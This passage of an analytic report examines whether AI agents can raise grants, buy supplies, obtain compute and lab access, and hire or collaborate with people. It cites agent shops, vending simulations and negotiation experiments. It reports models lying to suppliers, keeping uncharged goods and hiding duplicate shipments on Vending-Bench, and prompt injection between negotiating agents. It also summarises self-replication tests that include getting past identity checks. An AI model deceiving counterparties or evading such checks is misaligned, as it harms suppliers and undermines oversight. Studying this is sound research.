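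Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, could test this because two large US universities gave them about 1,600 confidential proposals to the NSF and 4,100 to the NIH, including unsuccessful ones. They estimated how much AI had contributed to each abstract by comparing its vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and of AI-rewritten versions of those abstracts. Many abstracts from 2023 onwards showed almost no sign of AI, while in another large group AI had modified roughly 10–15% of the sentences.

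At the NIH, proposals at the 75th percentile of AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those at the 25th. If the usual success rate were 20%, that would mean about 20% more grants. Qian and colleagues found no significant link at the NSF, but they had fewer than half as many proposals there, so they could more easily have missed a small effect.

The study compared each investigator's proposals with others by the same person, so the NIH result isn't simply due to better scientists using more AI. But AI may still not be the cause, because investigators may rely on it more for proposals that were already safer or closer to what the agency wants, a possibility raised in the paper. The study also measured only traces of AI in abstracts by human scientists, who applied under their own names. It shows that help with writing may be useful, but it doesn't show that an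 agent could win a grant by itself.

Proposals with more AI involvement also resembled recently funded work more closely. To test whether style explained this, Qian and colleagues had AI rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing the science, and the resemblance barely changed. The ideas themselves therefore seem to have been more similar to what the agencies had funded before. AI may have helped applicants fit their projects to a funder's aims, but applicants could also have been more likely to use AI on proposals that already resembled funded work.

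Funders disagree about how good AI-assisted proposals are. The Humboldt Foundation tested AI systems in 2025 and concluded that they could not independently develop a convincing proposal. NLnet (2026), a foundation that funds internet infrastructure, tried allowing moderate use of AI if applicants documented it. The result was an "avalanche" of immature proposals, and those involving AI were generally much worse than the foundation was used to. By contrast, Times Higher Education reports that across 12 large funders, the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025.

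These findings can all be right. NLnet receives different kinds of applications than a national research council does, and its staff may have noticed AI mainly where applicants used it badly. AI seems able to bring a trained scientist's weak proposal up to an acceptable standard. It also lets people with little to propose submit something that looks like an application, and a funder pays to review both.

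### Limits on applications

The NIH set the most direct limit: since September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, apart from training and conference grants. When it announced the rule, the NIH (2025) reported that some scientists had used AI tools to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. It also refuses to treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed any section of it. If the agency detects this after making an award, it can withhold further money or end the grant, and it may also refer the matter for a misconduct investigation.

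Without the cap of six proposals per investigator, agents could make up for mediocre proposals by sending many. If each proposal had a 20% chance and the decisions were independent, 40 proposals would almost certainly win at least one grant, whereas six would do so about 74% of the time. Real decisions aren't independent, so sending more would help less than this, but the cap removes most of the advantage. The number of applications now depends on how many eligible humans will put their names to them. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco, also requires the university's investigators to certify that the ideas are their own and that AI did not substantially develop the application.

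An honest agent therefore can't currently raise NIH money from start to finish, though a dishonest agent, or a scientist willing to sign a false certificate, might. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute consider bans on AI-written proposals unenforceable. Rees explains in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) that attempts to detect AI produce many false positives.

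Other funders have struggled to impose limits. The European Research Council (ERC)'s panels worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but some now receive more than 250. In April 2026 the council announced that most unsuccessful applicants would have to wait a year longer before reapplying. After researchers protested, the ERC (2026) withdrew most of the change within two weeks, keeping wider restrictions only for its large collaborative grants. In October, NLnet went further and banned the use of generative AI in writing proposals, except to help people with accessibility needs.

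UKRI (2026) presented its changes to how it assesses applications as a way to speed up decisions and respond to generative AI. Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that tighter finances have also pushed more researchers to compete for certain grants. Using AI to handle the volume of applications brings problems too. In September 2026, the organisers of a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call used AI to reject half of the applications before any human had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, they agreed to reassess all the applications (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

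Rees and Wilsdon would prefer funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to the investigators and their past work. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) explains why polished writing is losing its value as evidence. A coherent work plan used to show that an applicant had prepared seriously, but AI can now produce one in minutes. If funders follow Rees and Wilsdon's advice, writing good proposals will do less to help agents win grants, and new agents will be at a disadvantage because they have no track record.

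### When the pool stays fixed

Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants each send one proposal to a funder that can afford 200 grants, so each has a 20% chance. If an agent improves one applicant's proposal and raises its chance to 40%, the other 999 applicants can expect 199.6 grants between them instead of 199.8, because the funder still awards 200. If every applicant uses the same agent, each has a 20% chance again. If they each send two proposals, the success rate per proposal falls to 10% and reviewers have twice as much to read, but the average applicant wins no more than before.

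When the number of grants is fixed, one applicant can expect to win more only if others can expect to win fewer, however good the proposals are. Writing proposals better or faster wouldn't increase the total funding. But better writing could still help research if it let reviewers see more clearly which projects deserved support, and faster writing would save scientists much of the time they now spend on proposals.

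The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for early-career researchers come close to this model. Applications rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,066 in 2025 (Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals*, 2025). The programme had money for 1,610 fellowships, and 9.6% of eligible applicants won one (Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers*, 2026). If applications had stayed at their 2024 level, the same number of fellowships would have gone to about 15.5% of applicants.

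AI may not have caused most of this increase. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* attributes it mainly to a European campaign to recruit researchers from abroad while the US was cutting science funding. The increase lowers success rates whatever its cause.

The pool of money can also grow. The fellowships' 2026 call opened with a budget of €399.05 million (Cyprus Mail, *EU Commission allocates €399 million for advanced research talent*, 2026) and drew 21,627 applications. In October the European Commission added money, partly in response to the record demand. Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *European Commission* (2026) reports that the increase will support more than 700 extra researchers over two years, across the fellowships and a related doctoral programme. A government can therefore respond to high demand by spending more,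 although it may do so less often once officials suspect that agents wrote many of the applications.

Budgets can also shrink while applications grow. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that competitive applications to UKRI have nearly doubled since 2017 and that its award rate has fallen from 36% to 19%. UKRI's figures show 9,078 awards in 2020–21, when it was responding to the pandemic, and 3,567 in 2025–26, when it paused some funding calls. In the US, the number of researchers who won the NIH's standard project grant fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. One likely reason was a new policy of paying for multi-year grants in full at the start, which left less money for other applicants.

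To increase the total spent on research, an agent would usually have to find money outside these competitions, from donors, customers or investors. The university avatars may have done this by writing to graduates whom nobody else had time to contact, though some of those graduates would otherwise have given the money to another cause.

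## Buying supplies and obtaining compute, data and laboratory access

A chemist who has raised the money for the electrolyte project still needs solvents, computing time and a cycler to test cells on. Any approved customer can buy some of these, but others belong to an employer or a national facility, which decides who may use them and for how long. AI agents have become fairly competent at buying ordinary goods, although people have usually made the payments. People have also usually arranged the laboratory when agents do laboratory science.

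### The steps of a purchase

To buy a lithium salt, the chemist first decides which one, how pure, how much and by when. The chemist then finds suppliers that stock it, compares their offers and, if the order is large enough, bargains for a discount. Whoever controls the budget has to approve the order, as does the safety office if the material is hazardous. Many universities also require competing quotes above a certain price. After payment and delivery, someone checks that the right material has arrived in good condition. If it hasn't, they have to get a replacement or a refund, and work out whether any cells already contain the bad material.

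Some of these steps look clerical but involve scientific decisions. The usual salt in lithium-ion cells, lithium hexafluorophosphate, reacts with traces of water to form hydrofluoric acid, which damages the electrodes. An agent that buys a cheaper solvent containing slightly more water has therefore changed the experiment. If the cells lose capacity after eighty cycles, the chemist can't tell whether the new mixture or the water caused the loss. Switching suppliers halfway through can also confuse the results, even if the new solvent is equally pure, because the later cells then differ from the earlier ones in more than the mixture being tested.

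Comparing offers therefore requires knowing which differences the experiment can tolerate. Checking a delivery requires similar knowledge, since a buyer who only counts the bottles won't notice that the solvent contains water. Bargaining, approval and payment are easier to separate from the science. Once the chemist has fixed the specification, someone who knows nothing about batteries can negotiate the price and pay the bill. These steps also commit money, so a laboratory could leave them to people and still use an agent's scientific judgement for the rest.

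### Project Vend

The AI company Anthropic has tested agents on most of these steps by having them run a shop. In *Project Vend* (2025), versions of its model Claude sold snacks and other goods to staff at the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic described the shop as a preliminary test of AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources".

In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, contacted wholesalers and set the prices. It was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It was much worse at profiting from what it found. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold tungsten cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, at a loss because it quoted prices without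 checking what the cubes cost. Overall, the shop lost money.

This phase left out some of the hardest parts of procurement. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the agent never had to bargain with a real company or complain to one about a bad delivery.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave them better tools. The agent could now compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records of its dealings with them and always see what it had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became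 more realistic.

These changes happened at the same time, and the staff had also started to tire of pressing the agent for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models. But some of it evidently came from a checklist, which any laboratory could give its agent.

Anthropic also tried to automate approval by adding a second agent as chief executive. This agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic concluded that it had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Two such agents might both miss a legal restriction on a laboratory chemical.

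Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay so that it would have to check with a person before buying anything. Andon Labs divided the work similarly for the seven vending machines in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents chose the products and suppliers, and Andon Labs helped with ordering and restocking for a fee if an agent asked.

The shopkeeper did worst when people set out to mislead it. Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system in their own newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent began with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. It could find these items for sale but was poor at deciding whether the business should buy them. A chemist's agent would deal mostly with colleagues who want the project to succeed, but also with salespeople who want to sell it more than it needs.

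Agents can now pay for things. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. Dots can make purchases through accounts that their users connect. They work with more than 4,000 apps, and OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026) says users can review and approve their actions. Andon Labs has given agents their own bank accounts and debit cards, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, though all 15 businesses that the agents ran in that test lost money.

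### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulated vending business, where it can run many models under the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version, partly to test whether models can acquire capital. The best models of the time made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, sometimes because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

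The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It is a harder test of procurement. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and then offer a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain hard, deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business. Andon Labs found that the most successful models worked steadily all year and bought stock at good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

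Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) gives average final balances over six runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182, xAI's Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Progress has been fast but uneven. The earlier Grok 4.3 ended with $35, while Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, the model it replaced.

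Skilled people could probably still do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000 a year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's result. That figure is an estimate of what is possible, not a person's actual score, so the true gap could be smaller.

Some of the models also got good prices by lying. Claude Opus 5.5 told one supplier that it was paying a competitor $1.00 per soda. It was paying $1.35, and the competitor had refused its request for $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up on purpose, so these cases were not just memory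 errors.

Inventing a quote is manipulation, so these three models' scores partly measure skills that an honest buyer would not use. But honesty doesn't seem to have held GPT-6 Astra back, since Andon Labs never found it lying and it made the most money. Real suppliers may also remember a customer who deceived them, and a laboratory usually needs the same few suppliers for years.

The instructions may have encouraged the lying by making each agent's year-end bank balance the only measure of success. In a battery project, saving money on solvent matters much less than getting reliable results.

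### Bargaining over price

Experiments that test only bargaining can show more precisely what makes an agent a good negotiator. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with all the others, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Some were only about the price of a chair, while others, such as those between a landlord and a tenant, covered several issues on which both sides could gain.

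Agents with warmer instructions, which emphasised friendliness and empathy, reached agreement more often. But they got less for themselves in their deals, while agents with more dominant instructions got more. The participants chose their own instructions, so the warm ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. GPT-4o-mini is also far weaker than current models. Still, if a laboratory's whole project is waiting for one salt, failing to agree is far worse than paying a few dollars extra, and a warm negotiator would be the better choice.

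The competition also showed that agents have a weakness that human buyers lack. Some of the instructions used prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that the other side's AI then follows as a command. Vaccaro and colleagues found that established negotiation theory could not fully explain how well such methods worked. A supplier's agent could try prompt injection on a laboratory's agent.

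In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained over people's real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then had an agent with $100 to spend. Nobody approved the deals or stepped in once trading had started. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. On average, they rated the deals as fair.

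Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run led to real exchanges. In two of the runs, it randomly gave some people a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the stronger model's advantage was about 12–13%. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus.

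The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku. A laboratory with a poor negotiating agent might therefore overpay for years without finding out, unless it compared its prices with other laboratories' prices.

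Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its prices, once Anthropic took the sellers' asking prices into account. Vaccaro and colleagues found that dominant agents got better terms, but every agent in their competition used the same model, so only the instructions could make a difference, and with 120,000 negotiations they could detect much smaller effects than Anthropic could. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which agents bargained over real consumer products, also found large differences between models. Some of its agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

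Project Deal also had a specification failure, in which one agent bought its user the same snowboard the user already owned. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody could correct the agents afterwards. An agent ordering for a laboratory would need to know what the lab already has, which depends more on good records than on bargaining skill.

All these experiments involved cheap goods that many people sell, such as used bicycles. A battery cycler, by contrast, can cost as much as a car, only a few companies make them, and the price often includes installation and repairs. Agents may well be able to negotiate such contracts, but these experiments are weak evidence that they can.

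### Three ways to get compute and instrument time

Researchers can sometimes buy access to equipment the way they buy supplies. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour at published prices, and commercial laboratories analyse samples for a fee. An agent with an account and a payment card can get either without persuading anyone. It mainly needs to decide how many chip-hours to buy for the simulations, and whether to spend some of that money on the cells instead.

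Inside a company or university, access more often comes as a quota. The employer owns or rents a cluster of computers and gives each group a share of it. Researchers submit their jobs to a scheduler, a program that decides which job runs next, and many schedulers lower a group's priority once it has used more than its share. An agent that joins a group uses that group's quota. If it halves the time each simulation takes, it can run twice as many in the same hours, which takes programming skill but no negotiation. Someone has to convince a manager that the electrolyte work deserves hours that another group also wants only when the quota runs out. Groups often share instruments the same way, with a booking calendar in place of the scheduler.

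A fixed quota is a granted budget, so good research done within one is no evidence of acquisition skill.

Access to the scarcest equipment usually requires a competitive application. Researchers submitted 2,377 proposals for the James Webb Space Telescope's fourth year of observations, requesting about nine times the available hours. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme allocates time on some of the world's largest supercomputers through a similar competition. Battery researchers compete for time at synchrotrons, accelerators that produce X-rays intense enough to show what is happening inside a working battery. Many synchrotrons are free for researchers who publish their results, so a larger budget would not get them in any sooner.

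As with grants, a better proposal mostly wins hours that would otherwise have gone to other applicants, but some of these competitions rely less on reputation. Reviewers rank proposals for the James Webb telescope without seeing the applicants' names, and consider the team's expertise only after the ranking. INCITE also assesses whether the applicant's software can make good use of the machine, which an agent could show by writing fast code and measuring its performance. A capable agent with no track record might do better in such competitions than in those where an applicant's career counts as much as the proposal.

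The skill a project requires in acquiring resources therefore depends partly on how institutions allocate their equipment. If a university switched from competitive applications to fixed quotas for time on its electron microscope, an agent could do the same experiments with much less need to persuade anyone.

### How AI science systems get into laboratories

Agents that run laboratory experiments today mostly work with equipment that people have arranged for them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, is spending £6 million over nine months on 12 projects that test whether AI systems can plan and run physical experiments. The projects, funded through ARIA's *AI Scientist* programme, include searches for Alzheimer's treatments and better display materials, and work on what determines how long batteries last.

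In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for systems that could carry out "the full end-to-end workflow of scientific knowledge creation". It listed the stages as forming a hypothesis, designing and running experiments, interpreting the results and writing a report. The list does not include raising money, finding a laboratory or ordering supplies. A system could therefore meet ARIA's description without running an end-to-end project in the sense that the third step of the argument requires.

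People obtained the money for these projects. Teams applied for up to £500,000 each, and had to show that they already had a working system and that it could do the experiments. They would therefore have needed to identify suitable laboratories before the AI began any work. Some projects pair two organisations. Michaela Hinks of the company Edison Scientific, for instance, is working with Mathieu Bourdenx of University College London on why lysosomes, which break down waste in cells, fail with age. At the University of Liverpool, Andrew Cooper and Gabriella Pizzuto are giving a mobile robot scientist a better "brain".

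ARIA's list of projects does not cover who orders the chemicals and consumables. Each team must state clearly in its final report what any human did, so the reports should show whether people placed the orders for these 12 systems.

ARIA's own questions are about other abilities. In *Why we're exploring AI Scientists*, Rowstron (2025), ARIA's chief technology officer, most wanted to learn whether a system can work out why an experiment failed and design a better one. Rowstron also suggested putting the equipment of biology, chemistry and materials laboratories into one automated space and giving an AI scientist access to all of it. The aim was to encourage work across disciplines, but the agent or its human colleagues would also no longer have to ask each laboratory separately for access.

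*GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, shows how much an agent can do once it has such access. It reports on experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell extracts, without growing living cells. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the cost of producing a protein fell by 40%.

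The two companies arranged the access, and people still handled the reagents and improved the laboratory procedures. GPT-5 did make one kind of procurement decision. Because the gowas to lower costs, it had to weigh each ingredient's cost against what it added to the reaction. It never had to find a supplier or persuade Ginkgo to give its experiments time on the machines.

### Barriers that skill does not remove

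Many sellers and facilities want to know who is making a request. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, examined whether AI models could copy themselves to new computers and keep running there. The tests covered four abilities, including obtaining resources. Models from early 2025 could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and similar companies carry out on new customers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9 of the 20.

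Scores rose quickly after that. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the success rate of the best models on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. The tasks were simplified and included copying and running software as well as obtaining resources, so the figures don't show that an agent could open a real bank account. An agent also has no legal identity, so it could pass a real identity check only by deceiving the bank.

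In practice, a person or company passes the check and lets the agent use the account. Andon Labs did this for the agents that had their own debit cards. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra still refused to accept websites' terms of service. Accepting terms creates a contract, which many suppliers require before they open an account. An agent that always refused would need a person to sign up on its behalf.

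Other resources are available only through an institution. Suppliers of hazardous chemicals commonly sell to companies and universities but not to private individuals, even expert ones. The US National Institutes of Health applies a similar rule to much of the human genetic data it stores. A senior researcher has to request the data, and an official at the researcher's institution has to sign the request and take responsibility for how the institution protects the data. An agent could write an excellent justification for the request, but it could not serve as the senior researcher or the official.

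Government rules can block access even when the buyer has money and the seller is willing. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those companies could previously rent chips abroad that they could not import. An agent working for one of them may be good at comparing cloud providers and negotiating prices, but its access to those chips now depends on a US licensing decision.

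## Recruiting people and forming collaborations

Even with money, supplies and computing time, an agent running the electrolyte project would need people. Someone has to assemble test cells in the box of dry argon, and few people can image the thin film that forms on the electrode. AI agents have paid people to take part in experiments and hired staff for a shop and a café, using accounts and contracts that companies provided. There is much less evidence that an agent can persuade a scientist to join its project.

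### Paying, hiring and collaborating

If the chemist needs fifty test cells, a contract laboratory will assemble them for a fee. The chemist has to give clear instructions, but needs to know little about the people doing the work beyond whether they are competent. Afterwards the chemist checks the cells, pays the bill and settles any dispute about faulty ones.

Hiring a technician for a year is harder. A good candidate will want a steady wage, an employer that obeys labour law and a job better than the alternatives. The chemist has to judge from a CV and an interview whether this person will still be careful after months of repetitive work. Once the technician starts, someone has to set schedules, provide training, notice when the quality of the work drops and occasionally dismiss a technician.

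The microscopist already has a job and probably a queue of people wanting images. The chemist can offer an interesting problem and a share of the credit if the new electrolyte works. But the microscopist could lose weeks on a project that fails, so the chemist needs to understand what would make the risk worthwhile. An early-career microscopist may need a first-author paper, while an established one may care more about how the film forms. Once they agree to work together, the chemist has to report bad results as well as good ones, keep the microscopist's unpublished data private and settle the order of authors before it causes a dispute.

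Buying the cells mostly requires an agent to compare offers, bargain over price and check deliveries. Recruiting the microscopist depends far more on understanding a particular person. That understanding would also help an agent manipulate people, so some safety proposals would remove an AI's knowledge of people.

### Participants for psychology experiments

Psychologists often recruit through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Virtuous Machines*, describes a system of AI agents connected to Prolific. The system designed, analysed and wrote up three studies of visual memory and mental imagery. For the first study, it recruited 288 people, of whom 277 provided usable data.

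The agents decided how many participants they needed, set age and eyesight requirements, and wrote the code that created a draft study on Prolific. People arranged almost everything else. Wehr and colleagues gave the system a working connection to Prolific and a finished online experiment, including the consent form. They obtained approval from Bellberry, a research ethics committee, and limited the agents to the tools that approval covered. They also checked the draft and launched the study themselves. They say the system could have launched it with one more command, but they wanted a person to check it first. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout.

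Recruitment was a tiny part of the system's work. Each study took about 17 hours of computing and cost $114 on average, but setting up the experiment took 30 seconds and cost eight cents. Participants cost about $4,500, or roughly $16 each. The agents didn't have to persuade anyone, because Prolific had already gathered people who wanted to do paid studies.

Money and approval limited the research more than recruiting skill did. The system calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, but the study reused the data from the first. Recruiting 566 people at the same cost per person would have cost almost $9,000.

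A more recent system, *auto-psych* (2026), itself starts data collection on Prolific. In each round it recruits 40 people and pays them $1 each for a task that takes about three and a half minutes. It then uses their answers to revise its theories of how people think. Its developers wrote the template for the experiments. Participant payments come to $40 per round, so a granted budget of $400 would cover them for ten rounds.

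### Marketplaces where agents hire people

Unlike a Prolific study, which participants can do from anywhere, assembling a battery cell requires someone in the laboratory. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that attracted wide press coverage in 2026, promises to supply agents with people for physical work. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that workers list their location, skills and hourly rate, and software searches for and books them and pays them from a digital wallet. Typical jobs include collecting packages, taking photos and attending meetings.

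RentAHuman's market may be much smaller than its publicity suggests. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator to have reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, which is four cents per user a month. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed more than 70,000 registered workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles.

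The site also appeared to have many more jobs than it did. On 20 February 2026 its homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties" (paid tasks), but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found only 303 public listings. One listing can seek many workers, and the larger figure probably counted every opening ever offered, including those in old listings.

Most of the listings don't seem to come from agents either. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. The site labelled the requester as human in 676 and as an agent or bot in 71. These labels are unreliable, because users can choose their own and a person may have written a task that an agent posted. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty.

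None of these figures counts completed jobs. Of the 779 listings, 404 had already been cancelled. Others had the status "completed", but YeckehZaare could see only the advertisements, not the work or the payments. Landes describes a $40 job to collect a parcel from a post office. Thirty people applied, but the job still wasn't done. If that is typical, finding willing people is easier than choosing one and making sure the job gets done, but one example is weak evidence.

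Checking the work is difficult for a client that can't visit. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings asked for photos as proof and 31% asked workers to prove their identity. A photo may prove that someone delivered a parcel, but it wouldn't show that someone assembling a battery cell had let damp air into the box. The chemist's agent might discover this only weeks later, when the cell started losing capacity.

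Some requesters seem to want help with research. Across RentAHuman and one rival, 72 listings were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. Of these, 30 (about 42%) were for research fieldwork, compared with about 8% of listings labelled as coming from a human. But the 72 listings came from only 20 account names, so a few users could be responsible for most of the difference.

### AI managers and their staff

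Andon Labs, the company behind the simulated vending business, has also let agents hire staff for real businesses. In San Francisco it signed a three-year lease on a shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and other sites, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made offers to a handful, according to Good Morning America. Two people took full-time jobs, Fortune (2026) reports. In Stockholm another Andon agent, Mona, recruited baristas for a café through advertisements and phone interviews. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona also applied for the café's permits.

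Luna's judgement of candidates was erratic. It offered some people a job after about three minutes on the phone but rejected others with very good CVs. The founders of Andon Labs, who say they only observed the hiring, thought candidates who understood AI would suit the job. Luna turned some of them down because they had no retail experience, as a human shop manager might have. Nobody compared Luna's choices with a human recruiter's, and two full-time jobs would be too few for a useful comparison.

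Andon Labs legally employs the shop workers and guarantees their pay, so they have the same legal protections as other employees and did not have to rely on Luna for their wages. This also made recruiting easier. A technician considering a year on the electrolyte project would probably want a similar guarantee from a university or company before accepting a job from an agent.

Managing employees proved harder than hiring them. Luna made mistakes with employees' schedules within two weeks of the shop's opening, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café* reports that the café's agent often messaged baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces.

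Luna's clearest failure was its slow response to a shop worker who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

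A calendar reminder might have prevented that delay, and newer models may keep better track of their own policies. Becoming a manager people want to work for may be harder. Other employees described working under Luna as "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. An unhappy laboratory technician may leave and take months of practical knowledge with them. Poor work can also be harder to notice than lateness. Careless cell assembly, for example, might show up only as unusually scattered results, which an agent could mistake for an effect of the electrolyte.

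### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme

Collaborators often have to share ideas before anyone has published them, which requires more trust than an ordinary job does. A dispute in autumn 2026 showed that this trust can break down when one party is an AI system. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. CNN reported the objection in October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

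Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If Anthropic is right, Claude did not learn the idea from those conversations in training, and the biology team did not read it in them. The two groups could have reached the same result independently, since researchers looking for similar enzymes often search similar data. People at Anthropic could also have steered the agents towards a promising area without knowing about the Copenhagen work. A full record of the instructions they gave the agents would help show how much of the discovery was Claude's, and would be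 most convincing if an outside expert could examine it alongside dated records from Copenhagen.

The Copenhagen team had told Claude about unpublished work, as scientists do with trusted colleagues. A human colleague could have promised to keep the work private, disclosed any competing project and proposed a joint paper. An agent can make similar promises, but whether it keeps them depends partly on the company that runs it, which controls what happens to the transcripts and may be doing research on the same subject. The microscopist would therefore want to know who could see any unpublished images sent to the chemist's agent, and would need a way to check the answer.

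Credit could also be a problem, though agents might have an advantage. An agent has no career to advance, so it could offer the microscopist first authorship on every paper, which few ambitious chemists would do. But the company behind the agent may want to use the discovery to show what its AI can do. Major journals also generally refuse to list AI systems as authors, because authors have to take responsibility for the work. A person would therefore have to answer for the agent's part of the paper, and the microscopist would need to trust that person too.

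Whether an agent finds collaborators will therefore depend partly on its operator's reputation. After the enzyme dispute, a biologist might refuse to share unpublished work with Claude even if Anthropic did nothing wrong, and a more persuasive message from Claude would not address the biologist's reason for refusing.

### Copies in place of collaborators

An agent that needs more brainpower can use copies of itself, which it doesn't need to persuade. Anthropic used 950 agents for the enzyme search. If they all worked for the full 21 hours, they did almost 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one full-time researcher.

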